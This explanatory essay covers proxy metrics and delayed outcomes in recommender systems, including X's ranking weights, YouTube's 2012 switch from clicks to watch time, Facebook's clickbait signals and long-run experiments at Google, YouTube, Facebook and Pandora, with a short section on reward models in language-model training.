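# Delayed outcomes and proxy optimization in recommender systems, and what they predict for language-model training

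## What recommenders optimize, and when they learn whether it helped

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders choose the posts in a Facebook or Instagram feed, the next video on YouTube or TikTok, the films on a Netflix home page and the products Amazon suggests. Amazon deployed the first widely known large recommender in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media platforms made the technique central only in the 2010s, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Twitter, for example, introduced a ranked feed in 2016.

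Companies that run recommender systems want results that take time to show, such as customers who are still there next year or viewers who are glad of the hour they spent. A platform sees a click within a second, but it may take months to find out whether the click did the user any good, and often it never finds out. In the meantime it has to rank the next feed, so it uses what it can already measure.

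### How a feed is ranked

No platform can run its best model over billions of posts in the time a screen takes to load, so a faster, rougher step called candidate generation first selects a few hundred or a few thousand items for ranking. X (formerly Twitter) says in the notes to its published code that its candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a retrieval model that searches the rest of the site.

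A second model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each candidate. Engagement means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. The estimates rest mostly on records of how people with similar histories responded to similar posts. On X, the model makes about sixty predictions per post, including some for negative actions such as muting or reporting, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026.

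Sixty predictions do not yet make an order. To get one, the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. *Instagram Explore*, an account of how Instagram fills its Explore page, calls this formula a value model:

Value = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

Here P is a predicted probability and W is a weight that the company sets. In an earlier description, Instagram (2020) multiplied the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, but taking logarithms turns that product into a weighted sum. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a weighted sum of this kind is typical across the industry, though the full formula often has hundreds more terms. The paper came out of a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven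 large platforms.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a person's feed: a landscape by a photographer the person follows and a political jibe by a stranger. The four weights below are among those in X's August 2026 code, but the probabilities are hypothetical.

| Action | Weight | Landscape: probability | Landscape: points | Jibe: probability | Jibe: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
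| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| **Total** | | | **0.118** | | **0.213** |

X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it, which lowers the jibe's score to 0.160. The jibe still ranks first, although the user is two and a half times as likely to like the landscape. If the predicted chance of a report rose from 0.02% to 0.05%, the jibe's score would drop to 0.107 and it would rank below the landscape.

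The weights apply to probabilities, not counts, and rare actions need large weights to affect the sum at all, as JOPR explains. The weight for copying a link is 40 times the weight for a like, hence the title of a Russian news report on the release, Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), which means "copying a link is worth 40 times a like". But for the landscape above, copying the link contributes less than half as much as liking.

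Instagram tunes its weights by replaying past sessions and by testing settings on live users, with a search procedure that uses the results so far to pick each new setting. Many platforms want weights that keep the most people coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no consensus on how to find them. Experiments would require many large, long trials, and data from ordinary use don't separate the effect of an action from the differences between people who take it and people who don't.

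### Four levels of objective

The claim that a platform "maximizes engagement" is ambiguous because the weights and the long-run goals are only loosely connected. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can have an objective.

| Level | Use | Typical measures | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Judging the whole company or a team | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content | As a running total, with no set period and no comparison group |
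| Team goal against a holdback | Judging a team's accumulated changes | Difference in daily users, views or quality | After 6 to 12 months |
| Launch test | Deciding whether to release a feature | Difference in clicks, views or quality | After 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking formula | Ordering the items in a feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality | Within moments, for each item on screen |

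A holdback is a group of users whom the company keeps on an older or different version for months or years to measure slow effects. The paper gives no time period for the top and bottom rows. Engagement gives the ranking formula quick feedback because users respond to every post in the feed, even if only by scrolling past it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes this as engagement's great advantage as a target. Company totals also arrive quickly, but a rise in daily users may be due as much to a rival's outage as to a better feed.

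Retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, belongs near the top of the table. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that teams often have targets for short-run engagement, while leadership cares most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in it. If that is right, executives understood that clicks were not the goal. The difficulty is in connecting short-run measures to long-run outcomes, because a two-week launch test can count only the effects that appear in two weeks. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended, so the test showed the direction of the effect but not its eventual size. A holdback runs long enough to catch more of such an effect, but it measures many changes together. If a team released a feature after every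 two-week test, it would make 13 releases in six months, and the holdback would show only their combined effect.

### Outcomes and proxies

An outcome, also called the true value, is the result the designer cares about, such as whether a user is glad of the time spent. A proxy is a quicker or cheaper measurement that the designer uses in its place. What counts as an outcome depends on whose aims we consider. A growth team treats retention as the outcome and clicks as a proxy, but someone asking whether the product does its users any good would treat retention as a proxy too, since people also return to things they regret.

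Ranking items by an imperfect proxy can still help, though the proxy scores can overstate the gain. Suppose the proxy equals the outcome plus an unrelated error, and the outcome and error follow the same bell curve across items. An item that scores ten points above average on the proxy will then be, on average, five points above average in outcome.

Proxy exploitation occurs when an algorithm, or a person trying to get recommended by it, finds a way to raise the proxy while the outcome stagnates or falls. Lurid thumbnails, for example, attract clicks whether or not the video is any good, and they spread across YouTube until the company switched from clicks to watch time in 2012. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the usual summary of the problem: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

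### Late, noisy and unobserved outcomes

Designers fall back on proxies for several reasons, and discussions of recommenders often run them together.

The outcome may arrive late. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) describes an online bookshop that wants to recommend ebooks its customers will finish within 90 days. The outcome is well defined, and the shop eventually learns it for every sale. But new titles come in daily, and a shop that waited 90 days to judge each one would miss many sales.

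Noise is a separate problem that waiting does not solve. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that there is no good way to connect a single recommendation with its long-run effect. By the essay's calculation, a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok, is shown 20-second videos and skips half of them generates more than half a million interaction records in four years, or about 360 a day. If that person quits after 90 days, some 32,000 recommendations may have contributed to that one departure.

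Surveys of overall satisfaction are also noisy, often too noisy to guide everyday product decisions, according to an internal Facebook document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Randomized experiments and large samples help, but a company needs roughly 157,000 answers from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one hundredth of a standard deviation between them at the conventional 5% significance level.

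Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a post was of value to the person who read it. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) therefore treats value as a latent variable V, equal to 1 or 0, that must be inferred, as social scientists do with ideology or socio-economic status. The paper connects V with clicks, shares and other actions in a Bayesian network, a map of which variables depend on which. The network can encode, for instance, that a user must click on an item before replying to it. The objective is then P(V = 1 | behaviors), the probability that the item was of value given what the user did. No later event will confirm or refute that inference for a particular person and post, so it depends heavily on the assumptions in the network. Item-level surveys, in which users answer a question about one specific item, come closer to measuring value, but they cover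 only the few items the platform asks about and capture an opinion of the moment.

One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that every record a company will ever collect arrived today. The bookshop's problem would disappear, but the video company still couldn't tell which of 32,000 recommendations drove its user away, and V would still be hidden. Real platforms mostly face a mixture of these problems. Retention data, for example, is both late and noisy.

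### Counting delay in decisions

Resolution delay is the time, or the number of decisions, between an action and when anyone can observe its outcome. The number of decisions is the better unit for recommenders because, as Mann and colleagues point out, elapsed time matters less than how many predictions a system must make about a new item before it gets any feedback. For a popular item on a large platform, a one-week delay can mean millions of predictions.

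If a system makes one million recommendations a day and each outcome takes 60 days to appear, it makes 60 million recommendations before the first label arrives. A bookseller who recommends ten books a day and waits the same 60 days to hear back makes 600. If the bookseller is wrong about a title, the mistake affects a few hundred customers at most.

From then on the system receives a million labels a day, but they always lag its choices by 60 million recommendations. A new video that takes 1% of the traffic will have been recommended 600,000 times before anyone knows how its first viewers fared. The ranking formula may also have changed by then. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that X's weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. If X had been waiting on a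 60-day outcome for a post it recommended in mid-September, the label would have arrived after three changes to that weight.

A proxy lets the bookshop get feedback sooner, for example by checking the furthest page a customer has reached one day after a sale. Mann and colleagues prove that with an informative proxy, the error due to delay adds to the error due to having many items, whereas without one the two can multiply. But a system that updates daily on a one-day proxy can adjust itself toward that proxy about sixty times before anyone can check the results against the first 60-day outcome.

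### Training language models on human judgments

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also train on a stand-in for what they want. A model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, which does not by itself make it helpful. It then writes two or more answers to the same request, and people mark the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts human judgments by giving each answer a score r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts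 the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those people have judged. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers can also train a reward model on ordinary users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up in the app. Either way, the score is a proxy based on judgments that people usually make when they read the answer, before they have followed the advice or run the code for a year.

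## From clicks to watch time, 2008 to 2016

When YouTube began building its recommendation system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the top ones on a single "Trending" page. A person who mostly watched cooking videos saw the latest sports and music there. Few people watched the recommended videos, and most viewing came from searches and from links shared on other sites, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), a YouTube blog post by Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering.

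### A recommender trained on clicks

When Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about views. A view started with a click, so the engineers applied machine learning to the recommender to maximize clicks. Views rose sharply, and at first this felt like a success, as Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Then the team looked at user behavior and found that many people hopped from one video to the next without finishing any.

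Misleading titles and thumbnails were part of the reason. Someone searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a video with a thumbnail of a punch landing and a title about a knockout, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and go back to try another. YouTube was counting views, so a search that took five clicks to find the footage scored five times as high as one that took a single click.

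Clicks and watch time can easily rank two videos in opposite orders. For example, users might click video A on 10% of impressions (the times a recommendation is shown to a user) and leave after 20 seconds, but click video B on 4% of impressions and stay for 300 seconds.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 10% | 4% |
| Watch time after a click | 20 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Expected watch time per impression | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
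| Views from 1,000 impressions | 100 | 40 |
| Watch time from 1,000 impressions | 33 minutes | 200 minutes |

A model picks A if it maximizes clicks and B if it maximizes watch time. If YouTube showed B in place of A, that slot would get 60% fewer views but six times the watch time.

### The switch of March 2012

On March 15, 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in which videos to recommend. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow told Business Insider that he swung between pride and panic until he saw data showing that as many people were visiting the site as before and that watch time was rising. Later that year, YouTube began to rank search results by watch time too, and reported that people in its experiments clicked less and watched more.

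Cunningham and colleagues go further, writing that YouTube reported a long-term increase in retention after the switch, and they cite Goodrow's 2021 post. But in that post Goodrow reports only the drop in views, not retention afterwards. His closest claim comes from the 2015 interview, where he said that visits held steady, which is some evidence that the change did not drive people away. Both the 20% drop and the better results that followed come from the company's own account, and Goodrow described no comparison group for either.

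Sources from the time agree that people watched each video for longer, but disagree about how much longer and whether total watch time rose in the first months. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, a news report from 2012, put the average at 3.95 minutes per video, up from 3.39 in January, but also reported that views had been falling since January and that total time on the site was down. With 20% fewer views, minutes per view must rise by 25% to keep the total level, and a rise from 3.39 to 3.95 is only 17%. YouTube, however, said that total watch time rose immediately. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported a much larger increase in the average, from one minute to four within a year.

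comScore, an outside measurement company, found that YouTube's share of all online video views had dropped to 33.2% by September 2012. VideoNuze's *YouTube's Monthly Time Per Viewer Has Been a Roller Coaster Ride* reported that this was the lowest share in more than three years and that time per viewer had grown over the previous year.

### Predicting watch time with a click model

To rank by watch time, a platform has to predict it before the user clicks. Predicting it directly is awkward because most impressions lead to no watching and a few lead to hours of it. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described how YouTube avoided this problem by modifying logistic regression, the standard method for predicting clicks.

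Ordinary logistic regression turns what it knows about a user and a video into a score z, and converts the score to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The odds, p/(1 − p), are then simply e^z. During training, the algorithm adjusts the scores to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. Take N impressions that look alike to the model, of which k led to a click. Training then looks for the p that maximizes

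k × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives k/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), so the learned odds are k/(N − k), or clicks divided by non-clicks. With 1,000 impressions and 50 clicks, the odds are 50/950, or about 0.053.

Covington and colleagues changed one thing. They weighted each clicked impression by the time T that the user went on to watch, and left the unclicked ones with a weight of one. In effect, a click followed by four minutes of watching counts as four clicks if the unit is minutes. The quantity to maximize becomes

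(sum of T) × log p + (N − k) × log(1 − p),

and the same step as before gives

odds = (sum of T)/(N − k).

YouTube wants the expected watch time per impression, which is (sum of T)/N. The odds have the same numerator, but their denominator is N − k because it excludes the clicked impressions. If clicks are rare, N − k is nearly N and the difference is small.

Suppose each of the 50 clicks led to four minutes of watching, or 200 minutes in total. The true average is 200/1,000 = 0.200 minutes per impression, or 12 seconds. The learned odds are 200/950 = 0.211 minutes, or 12.6 seconds, about 5% too high. The probability p is no longer useful, because it comes out at 17% although only 5% of impressions led to a click. YouTube therefore ranks by the odds, e^z, rather than by p.

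In general, the odds overstate expected watch time by a factor of 1/(1 − P), where P is the click rate. This factor grows with the click rate, so the formula keeps some of the old bias toward clicks. Covington and colleagues report that clicks were rare in their data, but where clicks are common, the error can change the ranking. If users click one video 40% of the time and watch it for 30 seconds, and click another 5% of the time and watch it for 300 seconds, the expected watch times are 12 and 15 seconds. The odds are 20 and 15.8, so the video with the lower expected watch time ranks first.

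The method is still in use. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes log loss weighted by viewing time as commonly used, and proposes replacing it with a regression suited to data in which most values are zero. In a live test, the replacement raised both viewing time and revenue. It predicts watch time better, but does not settle whether watch time is the right thing to predict.

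Covington and colleagues acknowledged that "we rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction" and that they had to model noisy signals of it, according to a passage from their paper quoted in The Morning Paper (2016), a computer science blog. They preferred watch time because ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that users did not finish.

### What watch time rewarded

The switch to watch time addressed the problem that had prompted it, misleading thumbnails and titles. Most videos that used them began to disappear after the switch, according to Goodrow's account in Businessworld. But an algorithm that maximizes minutes watched does so regardless of what keeps people watching.

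Ranking by watch time favors long videos. If viewers give up on an hour-long video after 12 minutes and watch a five-minute video to the end, the long one gets 2.4 times the watch time per click, even if the short one covered everything they wanted to know. Some later prediction methods try to correct for this by grouping videos of similar length and fitting a separate model to each group.

YouTube denied that it would reward videos simply for being long. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, its August 2012 post for video makers, said that it was optimizing for how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including the videos watched afterwards, and that a comedy sketch that drags on will lose its audience. This is a fair point about padding, but the ranking objective that Covington and colleagues published four years later credits a click only with the time spent on that one video. A short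 video that left people keen to watch more would therefore get no credit in training for what they watched next.

Video makers were adapting within five months of the switch. According to the same post, some had shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, while others had lengthened theirs, hoping to gain more watch time. YouTube warned that both tactics might backfire. The two groups had drawn opposite conclusions about what the ranking rewarded, which suggests that much of this early adaptation was guesswork.

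Watch time also counts an hour that viewers regret the same as an hour they value. Goodrow admits in his 2021 post that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. In 2012 YouTube reasoned that people who watched more must be happier with what they found, and a YouTube help page from 2022 still said that longer watch time suggests a more valuable video. But by then the company also used surveys to estimate "valued watch time", the part that viewers rate highly. More recently, a YouTube director, Beaupré, said "we don't want to just assume that all time is valuable" in an interview reported by PPC Land.

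### Who exploits a proxy

The ranking model, video creators and the company's own product teams can each exploit the metric in different ways, although people often attribute all of this to the algorithm.

A ranking model cannot make videos, so it exploits a proxy by selecting existing videos that score well for the wrong reasons, as YouTube's click model did with the man in his living room. This requires no intent to mislead anyone. Changing the objective changes the model's recommendations almost immediately, as the one-day drop in views showed.

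Producers change which videos are available to recommend. Goodrow told Business Insider about a caller who had quit his job to make videos, which Goodrow considered misleading, and now feared he could not pay his mortgage. Such a person has a strong reason to work out what the new metric rewards. Producers learn this more slowly than a model does, since they have to make a video and see how it performs, but they can invent videos that were not in any earlier training data.

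Most ranking experiments split viewers into groups that draw on the same library. If a new formula leads producers to make longer videos, viewers in the comparison group see longer videos too, so the difference between the groups doesn't show the change. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that the experiments comparing ranked with chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but left out effects on producers.

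Product teams have targets to meet, and they can change the product itself by adding autoplay, sending more notifications or choosing which experiments to launch. Fortune (2019) reported that, starting in 2012, YouTube rebuilt its service and business around watch time, and that it used company metrics to guide both staff pay and the design of its recommender.

In 2013 YouTube adopted its best-known target, a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016 (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*). In August 2012 users were watching just over 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, so the goal was nearly eight times that level. Daily viewing had passed 500 million hours by mid-2015, according to a source who spoke to Business Insider. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) cites a YouTube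 figure from 2017 of a billion hours a day, so the company met its target on time or very nearly on time.

Goodrow defended the goal before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a case brought by a young woman who said YouTube and Meta had harmed her mental health. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned him about features such as autoplay and pointed out that his pay rose with the company's share price. Lanier also cited internal documents that mentioned outside research on the harms of watching too much. Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time" and that its purpose was to give people value, and he mentioned view timers and prompts to take a break.

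The goal alone doesn't settle who was right, because viewing hours can also multiply when more people have phones or when videos get better, and neither is exploitation. But it does show that watch time was a company goal as well as the quantity in the ranking formula. A change that adds hours viewers regret would therefore count as progress on both, and people would need a different measure to notice the problem. YouTube did add other measures. It began to demote sensational tabloid-style videos in 2015, and a spokeswoman told Fortune that the company changed the recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by surveys.

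The commercial motive is harder to isolate. Watch time suited the business because, as Business Insider noted, YouTube could show more advertisements to people who watched longer. But YouTube also accepted a sudden fall in views, the number by which the public judged it. Facebook was soon boasting of 4 billion video views a day, while YouTube had stopped publishing its count.

### Facebook's measures against clickbait

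Facebook had a similar problem with headlines. Its feed contained many links to articles on other websites. Facebook couldn't see people reading those articles, but it could see when they left the feed and when they came back.

Facebook's first attempts at measuring quality started from surveys. *Showing More High Quality Content* (Kacholia, 2013) described a model that the company built after asking thousands of people what made a post good, including whether they would trust the source and whether the post was an attempt to game the feed. The model used more than a thousand factors. Facebook tested it for a week in August 2013 on a random sample of 21 million users, who liked, commented on and shared the favored posts more and hid fewer stories. The company therefore judged a model based on surveys by a week of engagement. That December, it began to favor articles over meme pictures, again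 because of what people said in surveys (Kacholia and Ji, 2013, *Helping You Find More News to Talk About*).

Around the same time, Facebook started to record how long people spent reading a story after clicking on it, and whether they pressed "like" before or after reading. Will Oremus reported in his 2016 Slate article *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* that a like given before reading was a much weaker sign of what a person thought of the story than one given afterward.

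In August 2014, El-Arini and Tang (2014) announced in *News Feed FYI* that Facebook would use reading time to reduce clickbait. It would consider whether people who clicked a link stayed away for a while or came straight back to the feed, since a quick return suggested that the article had disappointed them. Facebook would also compare the number of clicks with the number of likes and comments, because if many people open a link but few discuss it, the headline probably oversold the article. In a survey behind the change, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

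The return-time measure closely resembles watch time and has the same weakness. Digiday pointed out at once that it might penalize publishers who deliver news efficiently. A reader who learns a football score in ten seconds and goes back to the feed behaves just like one who has been fooled.

When Facebook made reading time a broader ranking signal in 2016, it counted time only up to a threshold so that long articles would not gain an unintended advantage, as Fortune (2016) reported in April. If the threshold were three minutes, a 20-minute read would count for no more than a three-minute one. The weights in YouTube's published objective, which Covington and colleagues described, have no such limit.

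Facebook also checked one of its time signals against people's opinions. In the summer of 2014 it began paying several hundred people in Knoxville, Tennessee, to rate the stories in their feeds and explain their ratings. Its researchers wanted to know whether someone who lingers over a story likes it, since people also stare at things that shock them. They confirmed from the ratings that lingering was informative, but mainly when compared with the time the same person spent on other stories. A slow internet connection could also be mistaken for interest. Facebook added a version of the signal to its ranking in June 2015, according to Oremus.

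None of this got rid of clickbait. In August 2016 Facebook announced another measure, which Fortune (2016) noted was very similar to the one from 2014. Publishers may have learned to write articles that held readers just long enough, or the earlier measure may have been too weak from the start.

### Was slow feedback the problem?

The move from clicks to watch time slowed feedback only slightly, since a click is recorded within a second or so and watch time within minutes. The system from the previous section, which makes a million recommendations a day, makes about 12 in a second and about 2,800 in four minutes, compared with 60 million while it waits for a 60-day outcome. A model that retrains once a day would have nearly all of the previous day's watch times by the time it needed them.

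Evidence against a misleading video arrives faster than evidence for a good one. In the example above, viewers abandon video A after 20 seconds, while the evidence for video B takes five minutes. YouTube could therefore have measured quickly that the fight videos were disappointing people. But its recommender counted clicks, which didn't reflect that disappointment, so it would have kept recommending those videos even if it had had every click on the first day. YouTube took about a year, from early 2011 to March 2012, to notice the pattern, choose a replacement and launch it. The company spent that time on analysis and, by Goodrow's account, a great many meetings.

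Late-night viewing is a less clear case, because viewers may not regret it until the next morning. But that delay is still short, and a platform could ask them about the videos the next day. The bigger obstacle is that viewing records don't show regret, so a platform has to ask about it.

Delay probably did matter for the decision to switch. Goodrow's team saw views fall by a fifth within a day, but no launch test could measure whether viewers would be more inclined to come back a year later. They went ahead because they believed watch time was closer to what people valued.

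## Long experiments that reversed short ones, 2011 to 2022

A two-week test can show an effect in the wrong direction because people take longer than that to change their habits. Google, YouTube and Facebook have each described changes that produced losses at first and gains months later. Facebook also ran an experiment in which an early gain became a loss. If slow feedback led platforms to make bad choices, long experiments like these should provide the most direct evidence of it.

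### How a gain becomes a loss

*Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results get worse. People search more at first, presumably because they have to try again, but in the long run more of them leave.

To see how the timing works, suppose a platform starts sending more notifications. Usage rises by 2% at once, but the notifications also annoy people, who gradually open the app less often. If this loss grows toward 5% with a time constant of 60 days, the net effect after t days, in percent, is

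2 − 5 × (1 − e^(−t/60)).

A time constant of 60 days means that about 63% of the eventual loss has appeared by day 60.

| Day | Immediate gain | Loss so far | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2% | 0% | +2.0% |
| 14 | +2% | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| 31 | +2% | −2.0% | 0.0% |
| 60 | +2% | −3.2% | −1.2% |
| 90 | +2% | −3.9% | −1.9% |
| 180 | +2% | −4.8% | −2.8% |
| Eventually | +2% | −5.0% | −3.0% |

The effect crosses zero when e^(−t/60) = 3/5, at t = 60 × ln(5/3), or about day 31. A team that relied on the day 14 figure would launch a change that eventually reduces usage by 3%. An analyst who averaged over the whole test would see a gain until about day 68, because the early gains still count toward the average.

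Small reversals take longer to appear. If the loss grew toward 2.2% instead of 5%, the effect would not cross zero until day 144. It would then settle at −0.2%, which only a very large experiment could detect.

The team might notice the gain shrinking during the two weeks, but it could not tell from this where the decline would stop. Another change might also start at +2% but have a loss that grows toward only 1.5%, with a time constant of 18 days. Both effects begin to fall at the same rate, and on day 14 they are +1.0% for the original change and +1.2% for the other, but the original eventually settles at −3% and the other at +0.5%.

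Such errors also add up. If a team launched 13 changes like the first one in six months, the gains measured in its two-week tests would total about 13%, but usage would eventually fall by about a third.

### Fewer ads on Google search

Search ads can follow the same pattern. Showing more ads brings more clicks that day, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this "ads blindness" and the opposite change, in people who have seen good ads, "ads sightedness". Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain how they measured both in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, a post that summarizes their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015).

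Running an ordinary test for several months was not enough, because the immediate effect of showing different ads varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and this variation can be larger than the slow change in users' habits. The researchers found it "basically impossible" to correct for these swings with statistical models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

One solution was to add a post-period. Google shows version A to one group and version B to another for several months, then shows version A to both. Both groups now see ads chosen the same way, so if one still clicks less, it must have picked up the habit during the earlier months. Google also shows both groups the same version before the test to check that they start out alike. The drawback is that Google can't measure the learned habit this way until the treatment is over.

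To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added a group whose members change every day. Google tells its users apart by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. In an ordinary experiment, a cookie assigned to version B keeps it for months. In what the researchers call a cookie-day experiment, Google draws a new random set of cookies each day from a large pool that almost always gets version A, and gives them version B for that day. The users with those cookies see version B but formed their habits under version A. The click rates below are hypothetical.

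| Group | Version in past months | Version today | Share of ads clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A | A | 2.2% |
| Cookie-day | A | B | 2.0% |
| Fixed cookies | B | B | 1.9% |
| Fixed cookies, in the post-period | B | A | 2.1% |

The control and cookie-day groups have the same habits, so the drop from 2.2% to 2.0% is the immediate effect of version B. The cookie-day and fixed-cookie groups see the same version today, so the further drop from 2.0% to 1.9% must come from months of exposure to it. In the post-period, the people who had version B click on 2.1% of ads and the control group clicks on 2.2%, which confirms that a learned difference remains.

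The researchers followed ten changes to how many ads Google showed and how it ranked them. In each case, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve, like the loss in the notification example, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. The quality of the ads users had seen drove this learning. Quality meant the relevance of the ad and how good the page it linked to was.

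People who delete their cookies drop out of the test, so the method may only pick up something odd about those who keep the same cookie for months. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect such a bias to vary with ad quality, as their measured effects did. This is a good argument, but it rests on few cases. Each data point required a study of about three months, which left the researchers with what they call "extremely small data."

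In response to these results, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 so that the ranking took account of an ad's long-term effect on users. It later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but their post gives no revenue figures. In a 2022 commentary, also titled *Focus on the Long-term*, a blogger states more explicitly that showing fewer ads makes less money in the short term and more in the long term.

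*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a search engine showed some users 17% fewer ads, and the users who saw more ads were more satisfied. This need not contradict Google's finding, since a relevant ad may be what someone was looking for.

### YouTube's tabloid videos

YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015. Goodrow described the results in a book by the investor John Doerr, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdback group. With viewing at around 500 million hours a day, a 0.5% loss across the whole site would have been about 2.5 million hours a day.

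In his 2021 post for YouTube, however, Goodrow wrote that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, and he did not mention an early drop.

Both accounts could be right if watch time was down 0.5% in the third week and up 0.5% by the eleventh. But because the two figures differ only in sign, one account could also be mistaken. Goodrow's 2021 comparison is also vaguer. He compares watch time with "when we didn't place any limits", which could mean a group of users without the demotion or an earlier period. An earlier period would be a poor comparison, because viewing was growing fast anyway.

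In all the accounts, watch time ended up higher, but only the version from Doerr's book includes the early drop that makes this a reversal. In 2021 Goodrow was arguing that dubious videos do not get the most engagement, so he had little reason to mention three weeks in which demoting them seemed to reduce watch time.

### Facebook with fewer quality terms

Facebook kept one random group of users on a ranking formula with fewer terms for a post's predicted quality. The largest effects came from removing the terms for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements.

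After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Of the four reversals, this one bears most directly on how feeds rank posts, because ranking was the only difference between the groups. Clickbait raised activity while it was new to people but lowered it after longer exposure. But the evidence has gaps. The one-month result comes from a 2019 internal Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the size of the later loss, and the effect could have turned negative at any time in the 23 months between the two results.

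Like other tests that split only the viewers, this one did not measure how publishers would respond. If Facebook had dropped the clickbait penalty for all users, the long-run loss might have been larger.

### Fewer notifications

A Facebook data science team tested sending users only the few notifications it predicted they would find most relevant, such as those predicted to get five out of five in a user survey. Usage fell at first, but the team suspected that people who were happier with the app would eventually use it more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. According to the team's report, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), usage slowly recovered, and after a year the users who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the others. The team also reported that satisfaction had risen.

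The team would have had to reject this change under a rule that required a gain within two weeks. They kept it because they had a hunch, and because their manager, or at least the company, was willing to accept lower usage for months.

Click rates on notifications can mislead a platform even when no effects are delayed. Instagram used a model to predict who would click on its daily digest, a notification listing stories from the past day. Meta (2022) reports that the click rate rose significantly, but that many of the digests went to very active users who would have seen the stories anyway. To learn whether users would have visited without the digest, Instagram needs a comparison group that doesn't get it. The comparison also needs to run for a long time, because some very active users may be active partly because of the notifications and might gradually stop visiting without them.

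### Effects that grew without changing sign

Pandora, an internet radio service, varied the number of audio ads for almost 35 million listeners over 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016 (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*). Each of nine groups got a different combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Pandora could not always find advertisers for every slot, but the group assigned the most ads still heard 84% more per hour than the group assigned the fewest.

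By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or quitting Pandora, and only 18% came from shorter listening on the days they tuned in.

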